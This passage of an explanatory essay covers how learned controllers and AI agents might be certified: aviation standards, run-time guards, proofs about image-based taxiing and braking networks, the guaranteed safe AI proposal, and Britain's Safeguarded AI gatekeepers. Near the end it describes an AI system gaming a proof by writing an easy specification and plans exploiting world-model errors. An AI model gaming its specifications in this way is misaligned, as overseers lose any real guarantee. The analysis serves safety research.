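Supporters of process evidence can point out that DO-178C also relies mostly on process evidence. It doesn't require a proof that software is correct, and airliners whose software was approved this way have a very good safety record. EUROCAE (2026) reported in April that a symposium panel agreed that ED-324 suits the data-driven nature of AI. The panel included a chair of the committee writing the standard, so its agreement is not surprising.

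According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, however, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how engineers develop a network instead of on the network they deploy. The agency expects measurements of the finished network, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure and how strongly the output reacts to small input changes. A prover can establish this sensitivity for every input in a region, but the other two measurements depend on data. In an earlier FAA-funded project, Paul, Prince and colleagues studied networks that monitor a backup battery. They also concluded, in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023), that the traditional process-based approach is not sufficient for machine learning.

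The FAA's objection seems right for controllers. In ordinary development, each step produces something that a reviewer can compare with the step before, so a careful process is evidence about the product. A reviewer can check training data too, but can't work out from them what the network will do between the examples. The prototype ACAS Xu networks had better training data than most projects will have, and they still led to collisions. EASA's process might have caught the sudden change of advisory at 180 degrees, since the ends of an input range are an obvious place to test. It would have been less likely to catch the collision at 964 feet per second.

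### Certifying the guard instead

Under the standard ASTM F3269, engineers make the safety case for a run-time guard instead of for the network. ASTM first published the standard for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. It covers designs like Simplex. Engineers develop the monitor, switch and backup with a strictness that matches the hazard, and can then use a complex function that they could not certify by itself.

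It is not clear how much credit regulators will give a guard in practice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither regulator has so far relaxed its requirements for a network just because it is part of a larger system. The applicant would have to show that the guard stops the network's dangerous failures and doesn't share its weaknesses, such as dependence on the same sensor. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report that examined run-time guards among other methods, still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

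## Controllers whose task cannot be written as a formula

ACAS Xu is an easy case for a prover. Its networks take five numbers with known ranges, and when a property fails, an engineer can look up what the original table would have advised. Many learned controllers have neither advantage. A network that steers by camera has a precise goal, such as staying on the runway, but nobody can specify exactly which inputs it could receive. A general-purpose AI agent, which carries out tasks that users describe in ordinary language, often has no precise goal either.

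### Which images show a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that guides a small Cessna along a runway at 5 m/s, using pictures from a camera on the wing. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the runway. The network estimates both from the picture, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle:

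```
steering = −0.74 × p − 0.44 × θ
```

An aircraft 5 m off centre and pointing straight along the runway steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centre line. The runway's edges are 10 m from the centre line, so the safety requirement is that p stays between −10 and 10.

A network prover also needs a region of inputs to search. The network's input is only 8 × 16 grey pixels, but with 256 shades per pixel there are 2^1024 possible pictures, and nearly all of them look like static. A prover that searches all of them will probably find one that sends the aircraft off the runway, but that is no use to the engineer, because the camera will never produce it. Small regions around real photographs, like those in the robustness benchmarks, are too narrow. They cover sensor noise but not skid marks or a change in the light. The engineer wants the region to contain every picture the camera could take of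 this runway from a given position, but nobody knows how to write that as limits on pixels.

### Proving the loop against an image generator

Katz, Corso and colleagues got around this by training a second network to draw the pictures. Its inputs are p, θ and two numbers that account for what varies between pictures taken from the same position, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. It learned from 10,000 pictures made in a flight simulator. During training, another network classified pictures as drawn or simulator-made, and the drawing network scored well when its pictures were misclassified as simulator-made. This arrangement is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

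The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two can be joined into one network that takes four numbers and returns a steering angle, which existing provers can handle. The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell for all values of the extra numbers, and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, anywhere on the runway, it is close to the centre line after 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for starts near an edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn.

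The proof covers only images the generator can produce. The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for later work. To find what the generator could not produce, they measured how far each training image was from the nearest one it could. An alternative generator appeared to produce only images of the gaps between the centre-line dashes. A proof using it would have left out every image with a dash, and the prover's output would not have shown the omission.

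They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, after the first verification results led them to notice badly drawn pictures at the extremes. This seems reasonable, since the narrower range matched the training pictures about as well. But, as with MathWorks's power window, someone has to judge that the excluded cases don't matter. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out two further simplifications in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The pictures were reduced from 200 × 360 colour pixels, and the generator in the proof is a smaller network that imitates the one first trained.

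A newer experiment concerns emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away, at up to 30 m/s. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 picture, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and compared their results with those of Cai, Fan and Bak:

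| Pictures and generator | Verified by | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The researchers have not yet analysed the unresolved colour cells, except for three. The crashes are mostly due to the car's limited braking rather than the networks. The modelled car can slow down by at most 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s, and roughly 3,250 of the cells contain a starting state from which even full braking is too late.

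The complete result in the second row is weaker evidence about a real car. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, the grey GAN's pictures score only 0.45 against simulator pictures it was not trained on. They have about the right brightness but lose the structure of the scene. The new generators score 0.71 for grey pictures and 0.82 for colour. Their extra inputs also represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can say which conditions a proof covers. A proof that covers a GAN's two extra inputs between −0.8 and 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular weather.

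For the colour pictures, Akinwande and colleagues had to replace the distance-estimating network with one that is easier to verify, which raised the average error from 0.17 m to 0.38 m. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generators to a camera. The training pictures came from a simulator here too.

### Replacing the camera with error rates

Engineers can also leave the pictures out of the proof and describe only how often the network misreads them. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways. They ran it on 11,108 pictures with known positions and counted its errors. These are the results for the aircraft's heading:

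| True heading | Network reads "left" | Network reads "straight" | Network reads "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table describes errors in position. The researchers combined both tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, then used the program PRISM to calculate the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 m from the centre line or turns by more than 35 degrees. The size of the network does not affect this calculation, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. However, the error rates are estimates, and a version of the analysis that allowed for their uncertainty could complete no more than four steps in two hours.

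In the model, each reading's error is also independent of the one before. On that basis, the network would misread a straight heading as "left" five times in a row only about 0.26% of the time. But if low sun caused the first error, the next four pictures show the same sun, and a run of errors is much more likely. Păsăreanu and colleagues state two more assumptions, that their pictures represent real use and that conditions do not change.

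*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes how to combine error statistics with reachable sets. Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to set a limit on the next one. With 99 recorded errors, the next error stays below the 95th smallest with a probability of at least 95%, provided it arises under the same conditions. Suppose this limit is 0.2 m for the car that corrects half its distance from the lane centre at each step. A misreading of 0.2 m then pushes the car by 0.1 m, as the wind did in the earlier example, and the same proof shows that the car stays within 0.2 m of the centre.

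An error limit that holds for 95% of single readings fails about once a second at 20 readings a second, so engineers need a limit that holds for a whole run. The size of the error often depends on the machine's state. A single limit that covers the worst state would be needlessly loose in the others, so the method uses limits that vary with the state.

All these results lapse when conditions change. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) tries to measure when that happens. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target whose position it could sense only roughly. The paper's model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, and the vehicle succeeded every time. Adding a constant error of 2.45 units to the sensor lowered the success rate to 50.5%, below the guarantee, and an error of 3 units lowered it to 2.5%.

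A separate calculation used 1,000 new runs to estimate the chance that the original model still applied. The estimate was between 65% and 78% when nothing had changed, and zero for all ten offsets. This is a useful warning, but an engineer gets it only after collecting runs in the new conditions. The researchers also left out smaller offsets because they could not be sure whether those lay outside the model.

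### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

A camera-based controller at least has a clear goal. The goal is less clear when a user asks an AI agent to free up space on a company's server. A program can check that the agent never deletes a file outside the temporary folder, but the user wants something closer to "delete nothing that anyone will miss", which depends on what people will need next month. The agent's inputs are as hard to define as its goal, because they can include any text that someone might send it.

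Dalrymple and colleagues made the most ambitious proposal for extending formal verification to such systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components. Each has a counterpart in the Simulink chain:

| Component | What it does | Counterpart in Simulink | Example for an electricity grid |
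|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings | Plant model and proof assumptions | Equations for generators, lines and demand |
| Safety specification | Defines acceptable behaviour | Property | The frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | Design Verifier | A program that checks a proof for the grid controller |

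The proposal is more flexible than the Simulink chain in some ways. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a strict proof. Engineers who can't tell which of several world models is right can use all of them, weighted by how likely each is. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and over-approximate those effects where feasible.

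Of the four claims behind model-based design, the verifier supports one, that the system meets its requirements. People still have to establish that the requirements are right and that the world model is accurate enough. Showing that the running code matches the verified design takes separate work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists related research that would build chains of verified components from the hardware up.

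### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has run a programme based on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI, since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which would let an AI system's output take effect only after verifying it.

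The programme has since changed course. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped a competition for teams to develop specialised AI for the work because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities. The new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that £18 million had moved from that strand to open-source tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027.

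Its first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an earlier US defence research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified software, which included the core of an operating system, ran on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, and withstood sustained attacks by hired testers.

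A firewall is a sensible choice because it is much easier to model than most of the world. Its inputs are data packets in published formats, and its output is a decision to pass or block each one. But choosing a firewall takes the programme further from the general-purpose agents for which guarantees are hardest to get. Ammann still plans to move on to physical systems such as energy and transport as the tools improve.

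### Weak points in the world model and the specification

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can build an adequate world model for a general-purpose agent. The taxiing proof described the aircraft's state with two numbers, but needed 10,000 pictures to represent 200 metres of one runway. An agent that sends emails would need a model of how readers will respond and what they will do next. Boeing's engineers faced a much narrower question, how pilots react to repeated nose-down commands, and got it wrong. The Singapore Consensus favours research on formally guaranteed world models but says that they "remain challenging to construct".

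Engineers could train a world model on data, but a capable AI system makes errors in such a model more dangerous. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but the model classifies it as safe. An AI system that searches ten million plans will find about ten of them. They may also score among the highest, because a plan that ignores a real danger often looks cheaper or faster than one that avoids it.

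Over-approximation doesn't solve the problem either. A world model that allows readers to react to an email in any way is certain to include their actual reactions, but it can't be used to prove that any email is safe.

Harm is also hard to define. Ammann's programme considers specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the AI system did nothing. That works for an optional action, such as changing a delivery schedule, but it is far too lenient for an AI system treating a disease that would otherwise go untreated, since careless treatment can still be better than none. Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as harmful and how much risk is acceptable. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, because the people affected may disagree or may not know their preferences precisely.

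Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to describe the whole world. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the level of detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. A model for balancing a power grid can leave out politics and the weather on other continents. This reply is convincing for narrow systems, for which engineers have built plant models for decades. It is much less convincing for an agent whose users may ask it for anything.

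Engineers can verify what an AI system produces without verifying the system itself. If the system writes a firewall and a proof that the firewall meets its specification, a small checker can confirm the proof, however the system arrived at it. The system can also produce a replacement for part of itself. The Singapore Consensus describes research on turning learned skills into verified code. It illustrates the limits with a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises their mother the way they do. Checking outputs works for code, circuits and control laws because people can specify their required behaviour, but not for advice or negotiation, where the harm depends on what someone else does with the words.

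### Specifications written in prose

AI companies specify the behaviour of general-purpose models in ordinary language instead. OpenAI published the first version of its description, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. Under the Model Spec, a model should follow the instructions of developers and users within limits that OpenAI sets, and use its judgment when those instructions don't cover a situation.

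In model-based design terms, a document like this is a list of requirements that nobody has turned into properties. A rule such as "avoid causing harm" doesn't specify which deletions on the server are acceptable, so no prover can search for one that violates it. Evaluators can only try the model on examples and judge its responses, and two careful people may judge the same response differently. This method covers only a sample of the model's behaviour, so it has the same limits as other testing.

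A requirement written in prose has an advantage over a formula when something unforeseen happens. MCAS satisfied its nose-down property, but when the sensor failed, that property required the wrong action. "Don't endanger the aircraft" would at least have called for the right one, but only a controller able to recognise the danger could have followed it. A prose requirement therefore depends on the model's judgment, which is what engineers would most like to verify.

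Engineers can still write some narrow rules as properties and enforce them outside the model. For example, ordinary software can refuse every payment that the user hasn't confirmed. Like the cap on ACAS Xu's turn rate, this check works whatever the network's weights are, but it doesn't prevent the model from persuading the user to confirm a bad payment.

### When proofs become cheap

Formal methods have always been seen as too laborious, and Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. AI is changing this quickly. In October 2026, AI systems solved a famous open problem by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a program checked the proofs. An AI system that can do this should be able to take over much of the routine work of proving properties of software.

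A proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem is the right one to prove. This is seldom a problem in mathematics, where theorem statements are usually short and experts agree on what they mean. But a theorem about a grid controller includes the whole world model and specification, which may run to thousands of lines. If an AI system also writes those, it can make the theorem easy to prove. For example, a firewall that blocks everything satisfies the specification "No packet from a blocked address gets through."

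Dalrymple argues that proof checkers are harder for an AI system to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is right as long as people control the specification. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs grow, and her programme funds tools that help people audit them by revealing hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. An auditor can compare a firewall's assumptions with the published packet formats, but an auditor of the braking car would have to compare an image generator with the roads where people will drive it.
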